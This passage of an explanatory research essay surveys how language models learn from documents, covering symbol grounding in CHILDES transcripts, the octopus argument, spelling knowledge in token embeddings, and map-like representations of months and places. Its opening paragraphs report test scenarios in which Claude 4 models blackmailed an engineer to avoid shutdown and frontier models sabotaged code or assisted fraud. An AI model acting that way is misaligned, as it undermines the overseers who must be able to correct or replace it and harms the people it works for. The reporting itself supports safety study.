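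In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They think that when the model was given tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to predict an AI would do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

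Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, but training on them significantly reduced misconduct in those scenarios. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the researchers report that improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. So documents can affect what a model does as an agent, even when they don't resemble the test.

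It isn't clear why Anthropic's documents generalized better than the ones OpenAI used. Anthropic's may have explained more fully why an AI should act well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on chats in which the assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Chats in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. But Tice and colleagues' documents gave reasons too, so giving reasons can't fully explain the difference.

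The stories also don't show where the bad conduct came from, because good stories might correct it whatever its origin. Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic also said it had eliminated the blackmail behaviour from its models. Other misconduct still needs explaining. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios.

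## Scene descriptions in transcripts and the question of meaning

Researchers who study how children learn to talk record families and type out what everyone says. They often add notes about what is happening, such as "runs to toy box" or "dog is barking". CHILDES, a large shared collection of these transcripts, has a standard format for the notes so readers can tell them from the speech. In one example, a note describes a child taking a book from the mother. The child asks "what's that", and the mother mentions a book in her answer.

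"TL;DR:" connects one piece of text to another, while a scene note also seems to connect words to the situation in which somebody said them. If a model can learn from these notes that people say "book" when there is a book around, perhaps it can learn from text what words refer to, as well as which words follow which. Researchers call this connection between words and things *grounding*, after the "symbol grounding problem" that Stevan Harnad described in 1990.

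### Two tokens for every word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on CHILDES to see whether they would connect the notes to the speech. An ordinary model uses the same token for "book" in both places, so it could predict the spoken word by copying it from the note. The researchers prevented this by giving every word two tokens, one for notes and one for speech. At the start of training, the two tokens for "book" had no more in common than the tokens for "book" and "elephant".

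Transformers with 4, 12 and 18 layers were trained from random weights, and each experiment was run five times. The models were then tested on 100 common nouns, using short scenes that were not in the training text. In one *matched* scene, a child asks for a new book and then says "I love this", and the model should predict "book" as the next word. The *mismatched* version replaces "book" in the request with another noun, such as "toy", but the model is still tested on "book".

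The measure was *surprisal*, $s(w\mid c)$, which is the training penalty under another name: the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word $w$ in a context $c$. The benefit of the matching scene is the drop in surprisal:

$$G=s(w\mid\text{mismatched scene})-s(w\mid\text{matched scene})$$

averaged over all the nouns, scenes and mismatches. If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matched scene and 0.005 after the mismatched one, the surprisals are 3.9 and 5.3, and $G$ is 1.4.

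Surprisal fell steadily during training in the matched scenes, but levelled off early and stayed high in the mismatched ones. The models had therefore learned which spoken word goes with which word in the notes, although nothing in the tokens connected the two.

### The link to co-occurrence

The models might simply have memorized which tokens appear near each other. To check this, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both tokens for a noun. They then measured how much of the variation in $G$ between nouns these counts explained at different points in training. The explained share rose sharply at first and then fell, while $G$ kept growing. They conclude that the models first rely on co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

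The falling share is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on differences between nouns, not on the size of the benefit. Suppose a model needs to see the two tokens together 200 times to connect them well. Early in training, only the common nouns have reached that number, so the counts explain much of the difference between nouns. Once every noun has reached it, the counts explain little, even if the model learned every connection from co-occurrence. Every noun in the test appeared at least 100 times each in the notes and in speech, so something like this could have happened.

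The experiment resembles learning to translate between two languages, one for notes and one for speech. When Qorib and colleagues separated translated sentences from their originals, their model translated much worse. A similar test here could move the notes to the wrong conversations, which would keep all the text but break the pairing. Some of the benefit might remain, since Shao and colleagues' model matched more than half of its test words across languages after training on almost no translations.

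### Attention from the scene to the spoken word

Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*, which draw information from earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that carried information from the scene description to the prediction. In one test, a child paints a picture of a horse and says "my favorite animal is the". One head in layer 7 drew on "horse" in the scene description when the model had to predict the spoken word "horse".

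The researchers call these *aggregate heads*. A head counts as one if at least 30% of its influence on the model's error runs from the noun in the scene to the position just before the spoken noun. By step 20,000, the 12-layer model used about seven of them per test on average, mostly in layers 7 and 8. The researchers then switched these heads off, and for comparison switched off the same number of other heads at random. The table shows the average surprisal of the spoken word:

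| Scene | Training steps | All heads on | Random heads off | Aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| Notes | 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| Notes | 20,000 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs | 300,000 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

At step 20,000, switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the probability of the right word typically fell by more than half. Some increase was to be expected, because they had chosen the heads for their influence on the error. But switching off another kind of head, which collects information at the noun in the scene, had no such effect.

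An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, hardly benefited from the matching scene. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its compressed running summary, which doesn't let it look up an earlier word. Mamba-2, a newer design, also carries a running state forward but did benefit, so compression alone can't explain the LSTM's result.

### A scene made of words

The note about the book is also text, so the model never encounters a book, only one token that a transcriber typed for the object and another for the spoken word. Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their work could count as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to each other. It shows that a model can learn to connect two vocabularies from their use in the same documents, but not that either vocabulary is connected to anything else.

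The transcriber has also already narrowed down what a word might refer to. A child who hears "book" in a real room has to pick out the book from the furniture, the toys and the mother's hands. The transcriber's note reduces the scene to a few words, usually including the relevant one.

The version with photographs, in the last row of the table, avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the notes with the output of an image model trained only on pictures, and the speech with conversations about the photographs. To create a mismatch, they used an image generator to paint over the relevant object. The benefit of a matching scene was smaller but still clear. This is better evidence that a model can connect words to something outside language, but it doesn't establish that text alone is enough, because the model also received photographs.

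### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as sounds or marks on a page. *Meaning* is the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which is always about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. Text gives a model only the expressions, so more text doesn't help.

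They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

At first this works, since small talk only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. This is a new problem about real objects, and the octopus has no useful answer.

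Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, whose answers included punching the bear and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They expected any pure language model to fail at this kind of arithmetic, but larger models trained only to predict text could soon add small numbers. The octopus may therefore get much further than they thought. This weakens their prediction that a model's answers would reveal its lack of meaning, but it doesn't refute their main claim, which depends on their definition of meaning.

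Potts, Icard and colleagues were more cautious in their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They did not think it obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no conclusive reason why the models couldn't.

### Data that carries more than form

The main reply to the octopus argument is that real documents contain more than messages. Writers add scene notes, definitions, captions and worked examples, which carry information about meaning. Bender and Koller anticipate this reply and agree that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from a dataset that marks whether one sentence follows from another.

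They also discuss the marker "TL;DR:". A model might learn to summarize from this marker and its similarity to phrases like "in summary". They leave open whether the model has then learned to find summaries without understanding the text, or whether the marker supplies a training signal that goes beyond form.

Bender and Koller make their clearest concession when discussing programs. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the code does, and then has to run a program. Real code, however, often includes *unit tests*, which specify what a piece of code should produce for a given input. They accept that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

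That last condition now looks too strict. GPT-2 learned to use "TL;DR:" from predicting text, and Wu and colleagues' models learned to connect notes with speech in the same way, without anyone building in either ability. A unit test is another recurring format, and a model has to learn something about what the code does to predict the test's last line well.

The reply works better for code than for physical objects. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, and a programmer can write both down. By their definition, a unit test therefore contains examples of meaning, while a scene note about a coconut contains only another word for it. Word statistics can reveal some of the structure of the world, such as roughly where places are on a map, but by this definition that is only a reflection of meaning.

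The definition also makes the claim hard to test. Bender and Koller say that if systems that learn to translate from unpaired text matched the accuracy of supervised systems, this would seem to contradict their claim. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, in which case no translation score could be evidence against the claim.

### What assertions can settle

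*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turned the point about unit tests into a mathematical problem. Many tests contain an *assertion*, a statement that two expressions are equal. For example, a programmer might write `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3`. Since programmers mostly write assertions that are true, a model that reads enough of them could learn what the equals sign does.

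The theorems replace the corpus with something more generous, an *oracle* that answers any question of this kind correctly. If $v(e\mid\kappa)$ is the value of expression $e$ in surrounding code $\kappa$, the learner can ask whether

$$v(e\mid\kappa)=v(e'\mid\kappa)$$

for any two expressions and any surrounding code. After a finite number of questions, it must turn each expression into a representation $r(e)$. A second program, with no access to the oracle, then has to decide from $r(e)$, $r(e')$ and $\kappa$ whether the two expressions are equal. If it is right for every pair of valid expressions in every context, the learner has *emulated* the language.

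The first theorem is a positive result for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the oracle identifies as equal to the given expression. It then uses that string's position as the representation. "2+2" and "4" get the same position, so the second program can identify them as equal.

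The second theorem concerns expressions whose value depends on context, as the value of a variable does. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

Other programs have a different number in place of 5. `M` is the same in all of them, but the learner doesn't know its value, which could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` in a way that shows when they are equal.

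Suppose the learner checks the programs with 5, 80 and 1,000 and finds the two expressions equal each time. This fits an infinite `M`, but it also fits an `M` of 1,001, where the expressions differ in the program with 1,001. However large the numbers the learner checks before stopping, some finite `M` would have given the same results, so no learner can be right about every language in the family.

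This is a serious test of the reply, because the oracle gives the learner far more assertions than any corpus could, and they still aren't enough. But the proof depends on demanding conditions. The learner has to be right in every context, and the contexts can contain numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find `M` by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. A model trained on a fixed corpus can't choose its questions, though, so the corpus would already have to contain the right assertions.

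The limit also applies outside text. A person who could only run these programs and look at the results would also struggle to distinguish a very large `M` from an infinite one. A comment giving the value of `M` would settle the question, but the oracle's assertions don't include comments. Merrill and colleagues suggest that other information in text could count as additional oracles, and they say that they have proved nothing about natural languages. The theorem therefore shows that assertions aren't always enough, but it doesn't rule out that documents as a whole carry a good deal of information about meaning.

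### What an utterance leaves out

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates this dispute to an older distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, and speaker meaning, which somebody intends by it on a particular occasion. Merrill and colleagues' theorems are mainly about linguistic meaning, while Cheng and Cotterell (2026) derive a limit for speaker meaning in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*.

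In their model, a speaker in some context $C$ intends a meaning $M$ and produces an utterance $U$. The listener they study receives only $U$. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 2 bits for four. The listener's uncertainty about the meaning has two parts:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The first is what remains unclear even in context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, since people usually understand each other. The second is what the context would add to the utterance. If there are $k$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one satisfies

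$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log(k-1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The result follows from Fano's inequality, a standard theorem about guessing under uncertainty. A second version covers continuous meanings, such as colours, where the listener only has to come close.

The result holds for any representation of the utterance, including one from a perfect model with unlimited training data, because processing an utterance can't add information about what its speaker meant. Both versions also assume a single utterance, no chance to ask what the speaker meant, and a context that the speaker and intended listener share.

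The limit can be quite loose. Suppose there are 12 possible meanings, and an utterance leaves four of them equally likely. The best guess is right 25% of the time, but the formula only rules out accuracy above about 68%.

One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests used Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often omit a pronoun that the situation makes clear. After dinner, for example, "have chewing gum?" is understood to mean "do you have chewing gum?" The task was to identify the pronoun from a language model's internal numbers, whether or not the speaker had said it. About 20% of the sentences omitted it. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%, and none of the six models exceeded it. They did little better than a simple rule that scored 85% by using any pronoun in the sentence and otherwise guessing "I".

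However, the true ceiling could be higher. The researchers seem to have calculated theirs by sorting the sentences into 13 forms, one for each of the 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. This ignores the other words in the sentence, which may hint at who is meant.

In the other test, a speaker described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. The researchers used only the 38,975 rounds in which the partner succeeded. The models were given descriptions such as "Darkish red", without the three colours, and had to estimate the colour described. At one level of precision, the calculated ceiling was 70%, and all the models scored below it. The partners had a much easier task because they only had to choose between three colours they could see.

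The paper's title refers to learning from text, but the theorem is about interpreting a single utterance. It applies equally to a fluent Mandarin speaker who reads one subtitle without seeing the programme. That person knows what the words mean but can't tell who has the chewing gum. The theorem therefore shows that neither a person nor a text-trained model can recover what only the context would reveal. It doesn't show that the model knows less about meaning than the person does.

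Document conventions can give the reader part of the context. If a text $T$ records it, the relevant uncertainty is $H(M\mid U,T)$, which on average is no greater than $H(M\mid U)$. The theorem still holds, but its upper bound is higher. A stage direction saying that two friends have just finished dinner would make "do you have chewing gum?" more likely. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, so even an ordinary document supplies some of what their listener lacks. They leave the effect of added context to future work.

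A written note can help only with details its writer included. The note about the child taking the book omits where the child and the mother are looking. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

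## How models learn the spelling of words

Before a model processes a text, a program called a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. For GPT-3, the word "cheese" with a space before it is 9891, while the capital letters C, H, E and S are 34, 39, 36 and 50. The number 9891 does not indicate which letters the word contains, but GPT-3 can often spell such words anyway. *The "spelling miracle"*, a forum post about this ability, describes a test on about 60% of GPT-3's vocabulary. After one worked example, the model spelled about 85% of those tokens correctly.

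One explanation is that models learn spelling from documents that spell words out. A page containing "cheese, C-H-E-E-S-E" puts the token for the word next to the tokens for its letters, which gives the mapping directly. Other conventions give partial information. In an alphabetical list, a word that comes soon after "the" probably starts with "t", and perhaps with "th". Rhyming lyrics give hints about endings, though a model that relied on them might wrongly predict that "complete" is spelled with the same ending as "beat". *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that awareness of letters emerges only if the corpus contains explicit spelling.

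The rival explanation is that models learn spelling bottom-up, from patterns across words. For example, most adverbs contain a "y", so a model that can recognize adverbs already has some information about their letters. Tokenizers also split related words in different ways, which may let a model learn what the pieces have in common.

### Letters in a token's embedding

A model starts with a list of numbers for each token, its *embedding*, which is the same in every context. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe on 32,000 tokens to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens correctly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for a medium-sized GPT-2 and 40.9% for an Arabic model. It spelled none correctly when random numbers replaced the embeddings.

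Some of this success came from similar words, since a probe that has learned "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close relatives of the test tokens from the probe's training set, the scores fell to between 16.5% and 19.5%. But a model can have the information and still score low. CharacterBERT, which receives the letters of every word as input, scored only 12.9% on whole words in the same filtered test.

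Itzhak and Levy conclude that training to predict text encourages models to learn spelling. They write that the models did so "without ever seeing the characters coupled with the tokens". The second claim is an assumption, because they did not search the training text for words spelled out letter by letter.

Itzhak and Levy then trained a set of embeddings to spell before using them to pretrain a new RoBERTa model. After 1,000 steps, it predicted text no better than a model that had started with random embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports better results from supplying the spelling throughout training. Its method adds a representation of a token's first 16 bytes to the token's embedding. Models with 40 million to 800 million weights improved on standard benchmarks as well as on spelling. The results may differ because Itzhak and Levy's model could overwrite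 the spelling information as it trained. The newer result suggests that spelling is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show where ordinary models learn spelling.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used a simpler probe, with a separate classifier for each letter to predict whether a token contains it. Each classifier used equal numbers of tokens with and without its letter. They report an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J and 84.3 for GPT-2, compared with about 50 for guessing.

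The 93.7 figure is probably too high. Kaushal and Mahowald's scores for individual letters are above 93 for the easiest letters, which are rare ones like "q" and "z", but only 83 to 86 for the hardest vowels. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) argue that the published averages are the scores for "z" alone. GPT-J was 88.0% accurate across all letters in their own version of the test.

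### Lists, grammar and different ways to split a word

Kaushal and Mahowald looked for signs of several possible sources of models' spelling knowledge. Their probe identified 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. If models learned spelling mainly from alphabetical lists, the probe should have been much better at first letters than at later ones, so lists can't explain most of the result, though they may contribute.

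They also considered words written with spaces between the letters, as in "t h e". They expected this to happen mostly to common words, but the probe did slightly better on rare ones. This is only weak evidence against spelled-out words as a source, because documents may not spell out common words the most. People have more reason to spell out an unusual name or a difficult word than a word like "the".

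One probe, given only a token's likely parts of speech and name types, tested how much grammar reveals about spelling. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, so this information should help predict some letters. The probe's average F1 was 61.2 at best, well below the scores of probes given embeddings. F1 was highest for letters common in grammatical endings, such as "s" and "y".

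Their preferred addition to grammar was variation in how tokenizers split words. These are some of the ways GPT-J's tokenizer splits forms of "dictionary":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary |
| "dictionary" with no space before it | d + ictionary |
| "dictionaries" after a space | diction + aries |
| "dictionaries" with no space before it | d + iction + aries |
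| "dicionary" (a misspelling) | d + icion + ary |

The different token splits of a word, including those of its misspellings, appear in similar contexts, so a model can make better predictions if it treats them alike. It could memorize each connection separately, but learning the letters would cover all of them, including new misspellings. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that long, common words are split in an average of 213 different ways in a sixth of the Pile. Fewer than 20 remained when they counted only correct spellings, so most of the variation came from similar strings and from misspellings, which nobody wrote as labels.

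They tested the idea with simple word embeddings, which a program learns by predicting a word from its neighbours. When they split 5% of words at random instead of in the usual way, the probe's F1 rose from 63.2 to 66.0. When they split 50% at random, it fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in their small corpus.

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in transformers. During pretraining, they repeatedly picked a token at random and tried to split it into two smaller ones, about once for every ten tokens. After fine-tuning on questions such as which word contains the most "n"s, a model with 50 million weights reached nearly perfect accuracy, while an otherwise similar model with ordinary tokens did not reach high accuracy. A model with 275 million weights also benefited.

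Varied splits are therefore enough to teach a model a lot about letters. But Sims and colleagues added far more variation than ordinary text contains, and repeated splitting can break a word into single letters. The experiment doesn't show how much a normal model learns from the variation that misspellings and missing spaces produce.

### Changing the spelling of a whole corpus

Sato and Sasano changed how words are spelled in FineWeb, a collection of web text, in different ways and trained a new model on each version. They trained their main model, a 12-layer nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens.

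Sato and Sasano also used Kaushal and Mahowald's yes-or-no question, whether a token contains a given letter, but corrected for length. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe could do fairly well just by reading a token's length from its embedding. Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-J scored 84.0%, GPT-2 75.5% and nanoGPT 66.7%.

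In one version of the corpus, every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary was replaced with a fixed random string, so "she" might become "wij" everywhere. The text kept its grammar and its pattern of repeated words, but a word's spelling was no longer related to its meaning. In another version, each letter was replaced at random every time it appeared, so "she" might be "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in the next.

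They trained nanoGPT on each version with an ordinary tokenizer, and again with whole words as tokens:

| Tokens | Original text | Fixed random strings | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of words | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% score is the most surprising result. No word in that corpus had a stable spelling, so the model could not have learned letters from spelled-out words, rhymes or grammar. This contradicts the claim that awareness of letters requires explicit spelling, if a probe's success counts as awareness. The score fell to chance when the tokens were whole words, so the information must have come from how the tokenizer split the text.

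The whole-word model scored 61.2% on the original text, so splitting words is not the only way models learn spelling. With fixed random strings, the score dropped to 50.0%, which Sato and Sasano attribute to the loss of associations between spelling and meaning.

The effects are not additive. With an ordinary tokenizer, fixed strings lowered the score by 12.9 points, and random letters left the model 8.2 points above chance. These sum to 21.1 points, more than the original model's 16.7 points above chance. The transformations may also change how the tokenizer splits the text, so each difference is only a rough estimate of one source's contribution.

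### How merge rules reveal letters

Most language models use *byte-pair encoding*, a method that builds tokens by joining smaller pieces. The tokenizer starts with single letters and applies a list of *merge rules* in order of priority. Suppose it has to split "abcd", preceded by a space. If the rule joining "b" and "c" comes before the one joining "c" and "d", the tokenizer may produce "a" and "bcd". If the order is reversed, it may produce "ab" and "cd".

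With the first order, a token ending in "b" will rarely come just before one starting with "c" in the same word, because the tokenizer would usually have joined those letters. Tokens that start with "c" share this pattern, and a model can learn it from the token numbers alone. The model represents these tokens similarly without learning the name of the letter, and the probe can pick out what they share.

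Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a space in front. They shuffled the order of its merge rules and used it on the text with random letters. The probe reached 62.4% accuracy. They then replaced every token with a random one of the same length, keeping any space in front, so that neighbouring tokens no longer reflected the merge rules. Accuracy fell to 50.1%.

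Accuracy also depended on where the letter was:

| Token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a space in front | 49.8% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| Without a space in front | 73.8% | 61.2% | 72.5% |

This is roughly what the explanation predicts. The third letter of a token that starts a word is often next to a split, where the merge rules leave evidence, but the first letter comes after a space, and no rule joins letters across a space. Sato and Sasano also confirmed that letter pairs with low-priority rules appeared more often on either side of a split.

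This source of information is a by-product of the program that prepared the text, rather than a document convention or a fact about English.

### Letter sequences, word endings and sounds

English spelling also limits which letters can follow one another. To separate this effect from that of the merge rules, Sato and Sasano split ordinary text into groups of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on tokens inside a word and 50.1% on tokens at the start of a word. They attribute the difference to spelling rules, since only the later tokens depend on letters before them.

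The 50.1% is surprisingly low. If "ent" helps a model predict "erp", then "erp" should also provide some evidence about the letters in "ent". Some of the tokens at the start were also whole words, such as "cat", and the whole-word model had learned something about letters from ordinary text. With byte-pair encoding and tokens of the same lengths, the scores were 75.3% at the start of a word and 86.2% inside it. Sato and Sasano attribute the 25-point gain at the start to merge rules, but byte-pair encoding also splits words in more natural places, which may have helped.

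They then looked for sources that don't depend on splitting, comparing each result with the whole-word model's 61.2%. Reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "walked" became "walk", lowered the score to 58.2%. Also removing endings like "-ly" and "-ful" lowered it to 57.3%. So grammatical endings seem to help, though less than one might expect. (The paper also says that these models used byte-pair encoding. If so, the right comparison is 66.7%, and the losses are about three times as large.)

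The last factor was sound. Words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both a meaning and the letters "sl". Sato and Sasano tested the probe only on letter pairs that were absent from its training set. When looking for "l", for example, it might train on words with "sl" and be tested on words with "fl". Accuracy fell to 57.3% or 57.8%, depending on whether they grouped words by the letter before or after the target letter. This shows that the probe benefits from shared letter pairs, but not that sound is the reason. Words also share letter pairs because they have the same prefix or origin.

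### Did the study remove spelled-out words?

The whole-word model did better on original text than on fixed random strings, and Sato and Sasano attribute this to links between spelling and meaning. But the substitution also destroyed any explicit spelling. Suppose that "cat" became "wopu" and the single letters "c", "a" and "t" became "fe", "zik" and "ry". The line "cat c a t" would then read:

```
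wopu fe zik ry
```

Nothing in this line helps the probe predict whether "wopu" contains an "o". Leaving the single letters unchanged would not have solved the problem, because "wopu c a t" would pair the word with the wrong letters. Alphabetical lists would also lose their order, rhyming words would no longer have similar endings, and a misspelling would no longer resemble the correct word.

The 11-point drop for whole words therefore combines the loss of spelling conventions with the loss of bottom-up patterns. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that their experiments did not fully control for word lists and spelling rules in the training text. The whole-word model split text only at spaces, so it may have learned little from explicit spelling. It would have treated "c-a-t" as a single item, but it could still have learned from "c a t".

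GPT-J's 84.0% is also well above nanoGPT's 66.7%. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, so it may be better at finding the same patterns, but size is probably not the whole reason. The smallest GPT-2 has as many layers as nanoGPT and embeddings of the same length. If Sato and Sasano tested that version, its 75.5% must reflect differences in training or tokenization. More training text would contain more spelled-out words, but also more misspellings and more evidence about every other pattern.

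### From single letters to whole words

Knowing which letters a token contains is still far from knowing how to spell it. "Cat" and "act" would get the same answers from the probe. Even without that problem, 84% accuracy on each of 26 letters would give a completely correct set only about 1% of the time, if the errors were independent:

$$0.84^{26}\approx 0.01$$

Larger models spell much better than this. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave models three worked examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B got 94.41% entirely right, while Amber, a model with 6.7 billion weights, got 58.86%. Probes could usually read the first letter from the embeddings of the three better models, but were less accurate for later letters. They could read nearly all the letters only in later layers, after a sharp improvement about halfway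 through LLaMA3-8B. Sato and Sasano tested an explanation of what embeddings contain, so it may cover only part of how models spell.

Larger models also spell better. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on English words after giving it 20 examples. The version with 8 billion weights spelled between 62% and 84% of words correctly, depending on how common the words were. The version with 62 billion got at least 97% right, and the one with 540 billion at least 99%. The largest model managed only 63% in Thai, which was much rarer in its training data.

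Their experiments with T5, an older model, suggest how much explicit spelling a corpus might need. Fine-tuning the largest T5 on 10,000 spelled-out words raised its accuracy on rare words to 90%, compared with 65% when the part of the model that reads the input stayed fixed. For the most common words, the figures were 68% and 66%. Rare words consist of several tokens, which may also appear in the training examples. Most common words are single tokens, and a common word in the test could not also be in the training set. T5 therefore learned to spell the tokens it was shown, but this hardly helped it spell others. If pretraining works the same way, documents would have to spell out most of the vocabulary, which would take more than a few pages.

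Models' spelling mistakes give some hints about how they learned to spell. Liu and colleagues found that image generators using T5 wrote "accomidate" for "accommodate" and "Torondo" for "Toronto", and GPT-3 spelled "Nixon" as "N-I-C-K-S-O-N". Liu and colleagues suggest that T5 learned partly from pronunciation guides, which are a document convention. But people also misspell words by sound, so ordinary typing errors could have the same effect. For a set of irregular verbs, the generators also added "-ed" in 11% of samples, writing forms like "fighted" for "fought". This is better evidence of learning from grammar, since few documents would contain such spellings.

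Liu and colleagues list dictionaries, alphabetical lists, misspellings and words with dashes between the letters as possible sources of spelling knowledge, but they did not test any of them. None of these studies counted the explicit spellings in a corpus or trained a model with only those spellings removed. A program could find many of them by searching for runs of single letters next to the word they spell. Researchers could then delete the letters or replace them with a consistent false spelling, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If a model trained on the altered text gave the false spelling when asked, it would have learned it from those passages.

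## Months and places arranged by how words occur together

Calendars list the months in order, and encyclopedias print the latitude and longitude of cities. A model could learn how months and places are arranged from documents like these. It could also learn both arrangements from which words occur together, because writers mention December near January more often than near July, and they tend to mention neighbouring towns together.

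### Circles and maps inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for structures that need more than one dimension. In both models, they found the months arranged in a circle in calendar order, with December next to January, and the days of the week in another circle.

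Engels and colleagues then gave models problems such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144, and Mistral 7B solved 125. To test whether these models used the circle, they moved the starting month to another month's place on it and replaced the rest of the model's representation of that month with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 10 of the problems, so the circle can form in a model that can't do calendar arithmetic. This suggests that the circle comes from something simpler than practice at such problems.

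The circle may be a set of separate points arranged in a ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's representation of Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions on the ring also represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most about 6 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they moved a weekday's representation along the ring, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. They tested only weekdays, so the months may behave differently.

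Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places left out of the probe's training, its $R^2$ for the largest model was 0.91, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A similar probe for the year in which a historical figure died scored 0.84, but one for locations within New York City scored only 0.36. Adding a question about latitude and longitude to the prompt made little or no difference.

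A good score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the probe learned from the true coordinates. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could still do well by learning one position per country. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. In the largest model, this raised the error for the missing country from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, and accept that it could instead store a hierarchy of regions.

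### Four seasons on a circle

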